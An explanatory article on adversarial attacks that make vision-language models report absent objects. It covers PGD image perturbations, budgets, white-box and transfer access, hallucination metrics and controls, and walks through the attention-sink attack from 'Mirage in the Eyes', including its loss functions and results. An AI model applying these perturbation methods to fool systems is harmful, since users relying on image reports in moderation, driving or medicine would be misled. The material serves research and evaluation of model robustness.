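# Adversarially induced object hallucination in vision-language models

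## How vision-language models describe images, and how they can be attacked

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and answers in text. Papers also call such systems multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). They are used in content moderation, driver assistance and the reading of medical images, where decisions depend on what the model reports. Sometimes a model names an object that is not in the image, an error that researchers call object hallucination. This happens on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately by making small changes to the image. A hallucination that appears only because of such changes is adversarially induced.

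### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model from 2023, has a simple design, described step by step in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024). The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5 uses an encoder called CLIP, which was trained jointly with a text encoder so that matching images and captions produce similar vectors.

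A small network called the projector maps each of CLIP's vectors into the space where the language model represents words, so that the language model can use them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the original LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 uses a slightly larger network. Its output is a row of 576 visual tokens, one per patch, each the same length as the vector for a word.

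Meanwhile the user's prompt, say "Is there a fork in the image?", goes through the ordinary steps for text: the software splits it into text tokens and looks up a vector for each. The model then joins the two rows end to end, visual tokens first. This is where image and text meet. The same layers of the language model process the whole row, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw information from the positions before it, so the words of the question can draw on the patches of the picture. At the last position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the row and repeats. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

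$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the prompt, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. Each new token depends on both the image and the tokens already generated, and either can introduce a mistake.

Neo and colleagues point out that visual tokens correspond to no vocabulary entry when they enter the language model, though they move closer to relevant words in its deeper layers. To test where information about an object is held, the team replaced the tokens at its location with an average token and asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image again. Replacing the object's own tokens, about 13 of the 576, removed the object from a third of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the immediate neighbours as well, about 33 tokens in all, removed it from 72%. Most of what the model reports about a small object thus comes from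 the few tokens at and immediately around its location.

Newer models elaborate on the same design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes Qwen3-VL, an open model family that accepts images at their native resolution, so the number of visual tokens varies. Its encoder is a version of SigLIP-2, and its projector, called a merger, compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also uses a method called DeepStack, which passes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder through their own mergers and adds the results to the visual positions in the first three layers of the language model.

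In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one red object at a time in 64 photographs and supplied the edited version through only one of two routes, either the tokens at the input or the later features. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, editing the input tokens changed 65–74% of the answers about the object's colour, while editing the later features changed none. The later features can still affect answers, since on synthetic striped shapes, conflicting later features switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main input was clean and 81% when it was mildly blurred. Both routes start from the same pixels, so an attacker does not need to choose between them.

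### Object hallucination and its usual explanations

Suppose a photograph shows a table with only a plate on it, and the model describes "a plate and a fork on a table". The fork is an object hallucination, a statement that an object is in the image when it is not. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took the term from older captioning systems and restricted it to the presence of objects. Calling a white plate blue is instead an attribute hallucination, wrongly placing a cup to the left of the plate is a relation hallucination, and misquoting a menu is a text hallucination.

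*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture that a captioning model described as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", though the picture contains no fork. To find out where such words come from, the team trained two comparison models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and for this picture it predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, and its top prediction for the end of the sentence was "fork", the same error the captioning model made.

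That pull is the language prior, the language model's tendency to predict what comes next from text and co-occurrence statistics, whatever the image shows. In the product above, it is the part of $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q)$ that would stay the same if $x$ were a blank picture. One reason to expect a strong prior is that, as *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) notes, training the language model takes far more data and computation than training it to work with images. Neo and colleagues saw the effect in LLaVA, which sometimes kept naming an object after noise had covered it. They had to discard those images before starting their experiment.

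A model that has learned object co-occurrence, meaning which objects usually appear together in photographs, may also report one object when an image contains evidence of another. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) gives the example of a model that may answer "yes" when asked about a chair in an image with a table but no chair. Li and colleagues measured this pattern in four models from 2023, using MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with labels for 80 types of object. In pictures with a dining table, on average 56–66% of the objects that the models hallucinated were among the ten of those 80 types that most often accompany dining tables in the collection.

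The two ideas overlap but are not identical. Li and colleagues traced the pattern to the image-and-text examples used to fine-tune these models. Most of those examples derive from MSCOCO, so a model is exposed to co-occurrence statistics through pictures as well as text. In principle, the vision encoder or the projector could learn them too.

Most of the literature nonetheless attributes hallucination to the language model, including work on attention sinks, which are tokens that draw very high attention from the tokens generated after them. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this account dominant but incomplete. They argue that many hallucinations on short yes-or-no questions begin with faulty visual features.

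### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually hard for a person to notice, that is computed to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, years before today's vision-language models existed.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why a barely visible change to an image can affect a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes every value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change raises the score, so the score rises by $\epsilon m n$ in total, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. This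 total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. If a model's score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights that average 0.001 in size, then changing each value by about 1.6% of the brightness range in the direction that raises the score raises it by 5.3. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", the odds rise about two hundredfold. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect by comparison, because its changes tend to cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold, and attacks based on it worked on a range of classifiers.

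For a vision-language model, the attacker's task is a constrained optimisation. Let $x$ be the image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ the perturbation:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\ \tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every pixel value } i, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that falls as the model comes closer to the attacker's target $\tau$. An output-space attack optimises the image towards given words. To plant a fork, for example, the attacker can ask "Is there a fork in the image?" and use the negative logarithm of the probability of "Yes" as the loss. Xu and colleagues flip yes-or-no answers with a loss of this kind. The target can also be a second image, with a loss that measures how much the internal features of the two images differ. This is a representation-space attack. Zhang,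 Narayan and Sarkar (2026) use this approach on Qwen3-VL in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. It suits the model's architecture because, when two images are the same size, visual tokens at the same position come from the same block of pixels, so the attacker can compare them position by position.

The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker runs the image and the question through the model and computes the loss. The next step works backwards from the answer, through the language model, the projector and the encoder, to find the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Developers train networks with the same calculation, except that they adjust the weights and the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels. Every value moves one small step $\alpha$ in the direction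 that lowers the loss. Any value that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit, which is the "projection". Then the cycle starts again:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{k} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(x^{k}, \tau)\right)\right)$$

Here $k$ is the step number and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ is the projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the formula with a plus sign because their attacker wants to raise a classifier's loss on the correct label. They started PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that other methods using only gradients would not do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so applying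 the conjecture to vision-language models is a working assumption. A PGD attack on such a model may also fail because the loss was poorly chosen.

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Papers write it as a fraction such as 4/255 because an ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4, about 1.6% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The largest budget Zhang and colleagues test, 16/255, allows changes of up to about 6.3%. An attack may alter every pixel, as long as each colour value stays within the budget.

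### What the attacker has to know

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. Anyone can mount one against an open model such as LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen3-VL, whose weights can be downloaded. An attack without access to the weights and gradients is called a black-box attack. The attacker may still be able to send images to the model and read its answers, as is usually the case with a commercial service.

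A black-box attacker can compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and try it on the target. If it works on the target too, the perturbation has transferred. Szegedy and colleagues observed that a perturbation made for one network could fool a second one trained on different data. A transfer attack tends to be weaker than a direct one. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on perturbed images to keep its answers stable, a method called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

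Attacks on vision-language models typically use a CLIP encoder as the surrogate and rely on the target having a similar encoder. Zhang and colleagues put the usual budget for such attacks at 8/255 to 16/255. How well CLIP works as a surrogate should depend on the target. *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares the designs of three common models: LLaVA-1.5 contains CLIP itself, Qwen2.5-VL has its own vision encoder, and Qwen3-VL has SigLIP-2. Qwen Team continued to train SigLIP-2 after adopting it, so even the public version only approximates the encoder in the finished model.

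A white-box budget is therefore not an estimate of what an attack on a deployed system would need. Zhang and colleagues computed their perturbations directly on the target model, and did not require them to work on other models or to survive the compression and rescaling that many services apply to uploaded pictures. They present their budgets as what is needed to change the model's report under ideal conditions. An attack that had to transfer to other models or survive an upload would probably need a larger budget.

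## What counts as an adversarially induced hallucination

Vision-language models also hallucinate on unaltered photographs, so a false statement about a perturbed image does not by itself show that an attack worked. The statement must also be missing from the model's answer about the clean image. Let $f(x,q)$ be the answer to question $q$ about image $x$, and let $c$ be a claim that is false of the picture, such as "there is a fork". With a small perturbation $\delta$ computed for the purpose, $c$ is an adversarially induced hallucination if

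$$c \in f(x+\delta,\ q) \quad \text{and} \quad c \notin f(x,\ q)$$

where $\in$ means that the answer asserts the claim. The definition assumes that $\delta$ is too small to change what the picture shows, so that $c$ is false of both versions. Many systems also pick each token partly at random, and a single clean answer without the fork may be luck. The better comparison is then between two probabilities, $P(c \mid x+\delta, q) - P(c \mid x, q)$, which a tester can estimate by asking the same question many times.

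The false report depends on the pixels, since it disappears along with the perturbation. This matters for methods that detect hallucinations by testing whether a word depends on the image. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, cover the regions that receive the most attention with grey and measure how far the probability of the object's name falls. They interpret a small fall as a sign that the model relied on its language prior. On an attacked image, the same test could show a large fall for an object that is not there, because the grey patches remove part of the perturbation.

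### Kinds of false report

Suppose a photograph shows a white plate and a printed menu on a table. An attack on it can have five outcomes:

- The model adds an object, such as a fork beside the plate.
- It replaces an object, and reports a clock where the plate is.
- It denies a present object, answering "no" when asked about the plate.
- It gives a wrong attribute or relation, such as a blue plate or a plate under the table.
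- It reports false text, reading "soup" on the menu as "steak".

In the strict sense, a model hallucinates an object only when it adds one that is absent from the image or replaces a present object with an absent one. A replacement also denies the present object, and a test that checks only for mentions of absent objects will miss that denial. Under some tests, denying a present object also counts as hallucination.

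*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates claims that the image contradicts from claims that cannot be checked against the image, such as that a waiter is standing just outside the frame. A contradicted claim is better evidence that an attack worked, because two people checking it should agree that it is false.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims for any false content. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an attack designed to increase hallucinated objects, attributes or relations, with no target response chosen in advance. A targeted attack aims for one particular report. Models often make some error in long descriptions of clean photographs, so an untargeted attack has to raise the error rate above an already high baseline. A model would rarely mention a giraffe in a picture of a table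 by chance, so if it does so after an attack that aimed for a giraffe, the perturbation is the likely cause.

A targeted attack can succeed only superficially. A perturbation optimised for a "Yes" to the question about the fork may have produced features that resemble a fork, or it may only have raised the probability of the word "Yes". Asking about an elephant helps to distinguish the two, since another "Yes" indicates that the perturbation only made the word more likely. An open question such as "What is on the table?" is another check, because "Yes" doesn't answer it.

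On clean images, a model's yes-or-no answers tend to agree with its captions. Li and colleagues compared the two for two open models from 2023. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about the presence of 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. There is no reason to expect such agreement when an attack is optimised on a single question, so the strictest tests require the false content to appear in answers to several different questions.

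### Borderline cases

Some benchmarks provoke hallucinations on purpose and still fall outside the definition. *AUTOHALLUSION* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) questions a model to find which objects it associates with a scene, then edits pictures to conflict with those associations. It pastes in an out-of-place object, such as a cooking pot in an office; pastes in one of a pair, such as a coffee maker, and asks about the other, coffee beans; or erases an object that the rest of the scene suggests. The edits are visible, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the pasted objects look pasted.

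Erasing an object from an image shows most clearly how this phenomenon differs from an adversarial attack. If a model keeps reporting a keyboard after the keyboard has been erased, it is wrong because it didn't update its answer. An adversarial attack makes the model change its answer even though the objects in the image are the same.

The success rates in this work include inconsistent answers as well as wrong ones, and questions about position as well as presence. With GPT-4V-Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, inserting an object succeeded in 96.0% of the synthetic cases when the object was out of place, 98.5% when it was random and 93.0% when it suited the scene. For wrong answers about presence alone, the rates were 62.0%, 50.5% and 27.5% respectively. So expectations make a difference, but they cannot explain most of the 96.0% figure. Shrinking the out-of-place object from 400 to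 100 pixels a side also raised the rate of wrong answers about its presence from 43.5% to 78.5%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the vision encoder.

*Hallu-PI* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers of 12 models before and after a change to the input, using 1,260 altered images. Two of the changes, cropping an image and joining four images into a grid, alter what the image contains. Joining also alters the question, which now asks about the objects in, say, the top-left image instead of the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 78.3% of its responses before joining and 96.3% after, but the second figure partly reflects whether the model could find the right quarter of the grid. Misleading prompts raised the rate for CogVLM, an open model, from 36.7% to 93.3%, but these are attacks on the text because they leave the image unchanged.

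The remaining changes in Hallu-PI are noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as compression. They come closest to the definition because the scene stays the same, but nobody computed them to cause an error. Most of them had little effect. By the benchmark's count, 68.9% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 named in the unchanged images were absent, compared with 70.1% with noise, 68.7% with blur, 68.0% with weather and 74.5% with digital effects. Such results are a useful baseline for the effect of untargeted, unoptimised changes.

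A harder case is a genuine perturbation that makes a model hallucinate an object it already tended to report. Suppose one photograph shows a laid table and another shows a beach, and neither contains a fork. Asked about a fork, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 45% for the table and 0.1% for the beach, so its most likely answer is a correct "No" for both. To flip the answer, the attacker has to raise the log-odds of "Yes" above zero. They start at −0.2 for the table and −6.9 for the beach, so the beach requires an increase more than thirty times as large.

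Both flips satisfy the definition if the model always gives its most likely answer. The flip on the laid table is much weaker evidence, because the probability rose only ten points, from 45% to 55%, and random noise might have caused that. An attack tested only on forks at laid tables may succeed largely because the model already tends to report forks there, so a fair test would include objects unrelated to the scene.

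### POPE, CHAIR and judge-scored rates

Researchers mostly measure hallucination with tools designed for clean images. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half concern objects that are present and half concern absent ones. The original version asks six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO photographs. With TP for a correct "yes", FP for a "yes" about an absent object, TN for a correct "no" and FN for a "no" about a present object, the usual scores are:

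$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

False positives are object hallucinations and false negatives are denials. F1, the main score, combines the two, so a drop in F1 under attack does not show which kind of error increased. A model that answers "yes" to everything has an F1 of 66.7%, while one that answers "no" to everything has an F1 of zero even though it never hallucinates an object. The false-yes rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, measures object hallucination directly.

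POPE comes in three versions, which differ in how they select the absent objects. The "random" version picks them at random, the "popular" version picks the most common objects in the dataset, and the "adversarial" version picks objects that often appear together with the ones in the picture. The photographs in the adversarial version are not adversarially perturbed or altered in any other way, so a poor score on it is evidence of natural hallucination on difficult questions. For InstructBLIP, Li and colleagues' figures imply a false-yes rate of about 16% on the random version, 31% on the popular one and 45% on the adversarial one, without any attack. All three versions are still in use, for example in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

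CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) measures hallucination in free descriptions. Rohrbach and colleagues wrote software that searches a caption for the 80 MSCOCO object types, maps synonyms such as "player" to "person", and checks each object against the labels and human captions for that image. There are two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

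CHAIR misses false objects outside its 80 object types, as well as wrong colours, positions and text. POPE's yes-or-no format is easier to extend, and *H-POPE* (2024) adapts it to attributes.

Other researchers use a language model as a judge to cover more kinds of error. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) has GPT-4 compare each sentence of a description with human annotations of the image, then divides the total number of hallucinated sentences across 200 images by the total number of sentences. *OPERA* (2023) computes the shares of hallucinated sentences and hallucinated words for each image, then averages each share over all images. Wang and colleagues score their attack with a GPT-4 judge of this kind because CHAIR leaves out attributes and relations.

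To see how the measures relate, suppose a photograph shows a woman standing with a phone and a handbag. The model describes the clean image as "A woman is talking on a cell phone." After the attack, it adds "She is sitting on a bench." A tester also asks six POPE questions, three about objects in the photograph (a person, a phone and a handbag) and three about objects that are not in it (a bench, a dog and a car). The model's only wrong answer is "yes" to the bench question after the attack.

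| Measure | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | 6/6 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% |
| POPE F1 | 100% | 86% |
| POPE false-yes rate | 0/3 = 0% | 1/3 = 33% |
| CHAIR, objects | 0/2 = 0% | 1/3 = 33% |
| CHAIR, captions | 0/1 = 0% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Hallucinated sentences | 0/1 = 0% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Hallucinated words ("sitting", "bench") | 0/8 = 0% | 2/14 = 14% |

The same bench changes one score by 14 percentage points and another by 100, so a figure for an attack's strength means little without the name of the measure.

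### Controls

To show that an attack induces hallucinations, a study needs to compare the hallucination rate under attack with the rates on clean images and on images with random noise of equal size. It also needs to control for the model's bias towards "yes" and the length of its responses, and to check any automatic judge against human judgments.

The clean rate matters most, because a high hallucination rate under attack can consist largely of natural hallucination. Wang and colleagues report that up to 75.74% of the words in attacked responses were hallucinated, but their largest reported increase in hallucinated words is 12.74%. Comparing results image by image is also better than comparing averages. If 30 of 100 images produce a false report before the attack and 50 do so afterwards, the attack may have caused 20 new false reports, or caused 35 and removed 15.

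Comparing an attack with random noise shows whether the attacker's optimisation contributed anything. A simple control randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by the full budget $\epsilon$. If this noise produces as many false reports as the attack does, the model is fragile on those images, and the false reports cannot be credited to the optimisation. The noise in Hallu-PI cannot serve as this control for other studies, because its size may not match the attacker's budget.

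Bias towards "yes" can look like hallucination, and it varies widely between models. The original LLaVA of 2023 answered "yes" to 99% of the questions in POPE's adversarial version. LLaVA-1.5 is biased towards "no". Yin and colleagues' figures for the unmodified model on MSCOCO imply that it answers "yes" for about 10% of absent objects and "no" for 27% of present ones. An attack that only made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to answer "yes" would raise its false-yes rate without making it hallucinate any specific object.

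A bias toward answering "yes" can make a test seem more reliable than it is. Li and colleagues argue that POPE is stable because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% over four wordings of the question. But a model that always said "yes" would score 66.7% with any wording, so LLaVA was a poor choice for showing stability. Ding and colleagues use a stricter score, accuracy+, which gives credit only when the model answers both a "yes" question and a "no" question correctly. On their unaltered images, the original LLaVA scored 51.5% on accuracy and 6.3% on accuracy+.

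A longer response is more likely to contain a hallucination, even if the model is just as accurate about each object. If each object a model mentions has a 10% chance of being absent, independently of the others, a caption with three objects has a 27% chance of containing a hallucination and one with 24 objects has a 92% chance. Li and colleagues saw a related pattern when they asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption". Its captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and the share containing an absent object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

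An attack can raise CHAIR scores simply by making responses longer. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier attack did this with responses eight times as long as normal, and they report sentence and word counts to show that their own attack does not rely on length. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) warn that a defence that suppresses hallucinated objects can make a model say too little, so they report recall alongside CHAIR.

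Automatic judges also make mistakes. The GPT-4 judge in *OPERA* is not given the image, only written reference descriptions. It treats differences from them in number, colour, location or activity as hallucinations, so it may mark down a true detail that the annotators left out. The GPT-5-mini judge in *SAVAA* (2026) receives the image, with instructions to flag only what the image clearly contradicts. In an attack study, such a judge should receive the clean image, since the perturbation might mislead the judge too.

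A response's style can also affect the score a judge model gives it. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave inflated accuracy and detail scores to the repetitive text produced by one method for LLaVA-1.5. If an attack changes how a model writes, the judge's errors may differ between clean and perturbed responses, and subtracting the clean rate will not remove them, so people need to check samples of both. Wu and colleagues checked their automatic evaluation by hand and found that the verdict was right for 92.6% of the questions and answers in successful cases. Because that figure covers only cases counted as successes, it can't be used to estimate how many hallucinations the judge missed.

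## Raising the hallucination rate through attention sinks

The untargeted attack in *Mirage in the Eyes* creates attention sinks in a model's description of a picture, which makes the model write more false statements. Wang and colleagues presented the attack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 and call it the first hallucination attack.

### What an attention sink is

Attention lets a token draw on earlier ones in proportion to weights, which the model computes by comparing the token with each of them. For token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the weight is

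$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the model computes from the two tokens. The weights always add up to 1, so a token that needs little from what came before must still spend all of its attention somewhere. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, report a widely discussed explanation of sinks, which is that this surplus collects on a few tokens. A sink in their sense has two properties: it draws extremely high attention and it carries little information. In LLaMA, the language model family behind many early vision-language models, the first token often draws the most attention of all in 98% of the attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own set of weights.

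Visual tokens can be sinks too. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found over 90% of visual sinks in the image background, and suggests that vision-language models inherit them from the language model. But the sinks that matter for the attack are in the response. In a long description, a comma or full stop sometimes draws heavy attention from all the tokens after it. In an attention grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to, such a sink appears as a vertical stripe, which papers call a columnar pattern. *KVSmooth* (2026) credits OPERA with extending the idea of attention sinks from the first token to these later ones and linking them to hallucination.

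The link between attention sinks and hallucination seems plausible because each token has a fixed total of attention to distribute. If a comma takes 60% of a later token's attention, LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, the prompt and the rest of the description share the other 40%. Shukla and Kira (2026), who introduce *SAGE*, a method for reducing hallucination, argue that the model therefore underuses the image and falls back on its language prior.

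### Where descriptions drift from the picture

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to instruction tuning, when developers train a model on example questions and answers about images. Other models wrote many of those answers. GPT-4, for example, used captions and object coordinates to write the answers in LLaVA-Instruct-150k, a dataset used to train LLaVA, Shikra and InstructBLIP. The answers tend to describe the picture first and then move on to a general summary, trivial details or loose associations. One answer about three zebras in a zoo goes on to explain what zoos do for conservation.

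To measure the drift, the team computed each sentence's CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence. In LLaVA-Instruct-150k and a second dataset, ALLaVA-4V, the score fell markedly after the first few sentences. Descriptions by InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 showed the same decline. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a sentence is hallucinated, since a true remark about the mood of a scene may also score low.

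Wang and colleagues next found the sinks in the models' descriptions and compared the average score before and after them. The average was clearly lower after the sinks, including in MiniGPT-4, which had different training data. They conclude that the sink appears where the response turns from description to association. But if the score declines over the whole response, the average before almost any point will be higher than the average after it. Showing that sinks mark the turn would require comparing them with ordinary commas and full stops at similar positions.

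Shukla and Kira offer separate support, finding that 88.4% of hallucination errors in descriptions of images from MSCOCO and a benchmark called HalluBench came within five tokens after a sink. Their method treats punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and" as sinks, and these are common in any description. In LLaVA-1.5's description of a clock tower, printed in *Mirage in the Eyes*, 37 of the 66 words (56%) come within five words after a punctuation mark or "and". The share is 70% without the opening sentence, which has no text before it. So most of the 88.4% could reflect how common punctuation marks and conjunctions are.

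Wang and colleagues also suggest why a comma might do harm. In the models' later layers, the internal vectors of sink tokens resemble the average vector of the image and prompt more than those of other response tokens do. They hypothesise that the model uses the sink as a summary of the input, so later tokens need not attend to distant ones. The summary is incomplete because a single token cannot hold a whole image, and misleading because the model was trained on answers in which loosely related text follows the sink.

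Researchers disagree about whether sinks hold any content. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes two views. One is that sinks are purely structural, because in language models they pass on almost no information. The other is that sinks carry meaningful information about the whole input, as they appear to do in some vision encoders. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that removing visual sinks did not change performance, and that their share of attention moved to sinks in the text. That result concerns sinks in the image, so it doesn't rule out that a comma in the response works as a summary.

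### How the attack works

The attacker needs white-box access to one model and starts by asking it to describe the image in detail. The rest is a loop of 30 rounds:

1. The model writes a description of the current version of the image.
2. The attacker reads out the model's internal vectors from a late layer, the second or third from last, and averages those of the image and prompt into a single vector $\bar{h}$.
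3. The attacker compares $\bar{h}$ with the vector $h_i$ of each token in the description. The token with the highest cosine similarity, at position $s$, is the likeliest sink.
4. The attacker computes a loss from two parts and takes one PGD step to lower it.

The first part, the attention loss, makes the tokens after position $s$ attend to it. In essence it is the average negative logarithm of the attention they give it:

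$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i>s} \log a_{is}$$

with $n$ the number of tokens after $s$. If each of them gives the chosen token 5% of its attention, the loss is 3.0. At 50% it is 0.7. Lowering the loss therefore produces the vertical stripe.

The embedding loss works on what the chosen token holds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} = \max\big(0,\ \sigma - \cos(h_s, \bar{h})\big)$$

One part of the loss pulls the token's vector towards the average of the input until the similarity reaches a threshold $\sigma$. Wang and colleagues stop there because they want the token to hold an incomplete summary. They set the threshold for each model from the similarities they observed in natural sinks. The total loss adds the two parts with equal weight.

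The chosen token can change from one round to the next. In one example with LLaVA-1.5, the picture shows a man at a table with a bowl of cereal. The chosen token was "items" in the first round, later "is" and "hand", and a punctuation mark by round 18. Over the same rounds, the description changed to include a cup, then the man holding a spoon, then the man holding a bowl, and finally a woman instead of the man.

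Neither loss is defined in terms of particular words or objects, so the attack needs no target sentence or second image. It uses only numbers that the model computes anyway and can run on any image, but the attacker cannot control what the model will invent. Neither loss measures whether the new text is false, so the attack raises the hallucination rate only if sinks, or some side effect of creating them, lead to errors.

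### Results on four open models

Wang and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, all from 2023, on HalluBench, where GPT-4 checks each generated sentence against human annotations. The main results use beam search, in which the model keeps several candidate texts (three here) and extends the most probable ones. The table gives the average percentage of sentences with a hallucination, and the rates for random noise.

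| Model | Clean | Attack, 2/255 | Noise, 2/255 | Attack, 5/255 | Noise, 5/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.91 | 64.92 | 60.34 | 68.41 | 63.27 | 66.79 | 60.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.62 | 60.26 | 57.37 | 62.36 | 59.12 | 65.07 | 57.39 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.13 | 61.42 | 63.35 | 61.02 | 61.11 | 64.59 | 58.70 |
| Shikra | 52.95 | 56.04 | 56.07 | 57.88 | 51.88 | 56.31 | 51.75 |

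The attack raised the hallucination rate in every case, but the models already hallucinated in more than half of their sentences without it. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions averaged 4.60 sentences, of which 2.68 contained a hallucination. Under the attack at 8/255, they averaged 4.53 sentences, of which 2.92 did. This increase of 0.24 is about one more sentence with a hallucination in every four descriptions. The number of hallucinated words fell from 79.08 to 75.45 per description because the descriptions became shorter.

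The choice of decoding method affects the hallucination rate more than the attack does. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 45.17% of its sentences with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Its rate with beam search was 14 points higher, and the strongest attack on it under beam search added about five points. InstructBLIP's rate on clean images ranged from 49.39% with nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the likeliest tokens, to 68.05% with greedy decoding.

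The largest white-box increase was in Shikra with greedy decoding, from 45.70% to 56.02% at 8/255. Across all four models, three budgets and three decoding methods, the sentence rate rose by 4.4 points on average. Wang and colleagues wanted to preserve the quality of the responses because garbled text would alert users, and they report that quality stayed high when GPT-4 graded grammar and fluency.

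Human experts sorted the errors into five types: a wrong main object, a wrong number of objects, a wrong attribute or relation, an invented detail described at length, and an invented detail mentioned in passing. The open models mostly invented content. In one example, before the attack, InstructBLIP described a dog leaping for a frisbee in a swimming pool, and after it, the model placed the dog in a stadium in front of a large audience. LLaVA-1.5 added a person standing near the foot of a clock tower.

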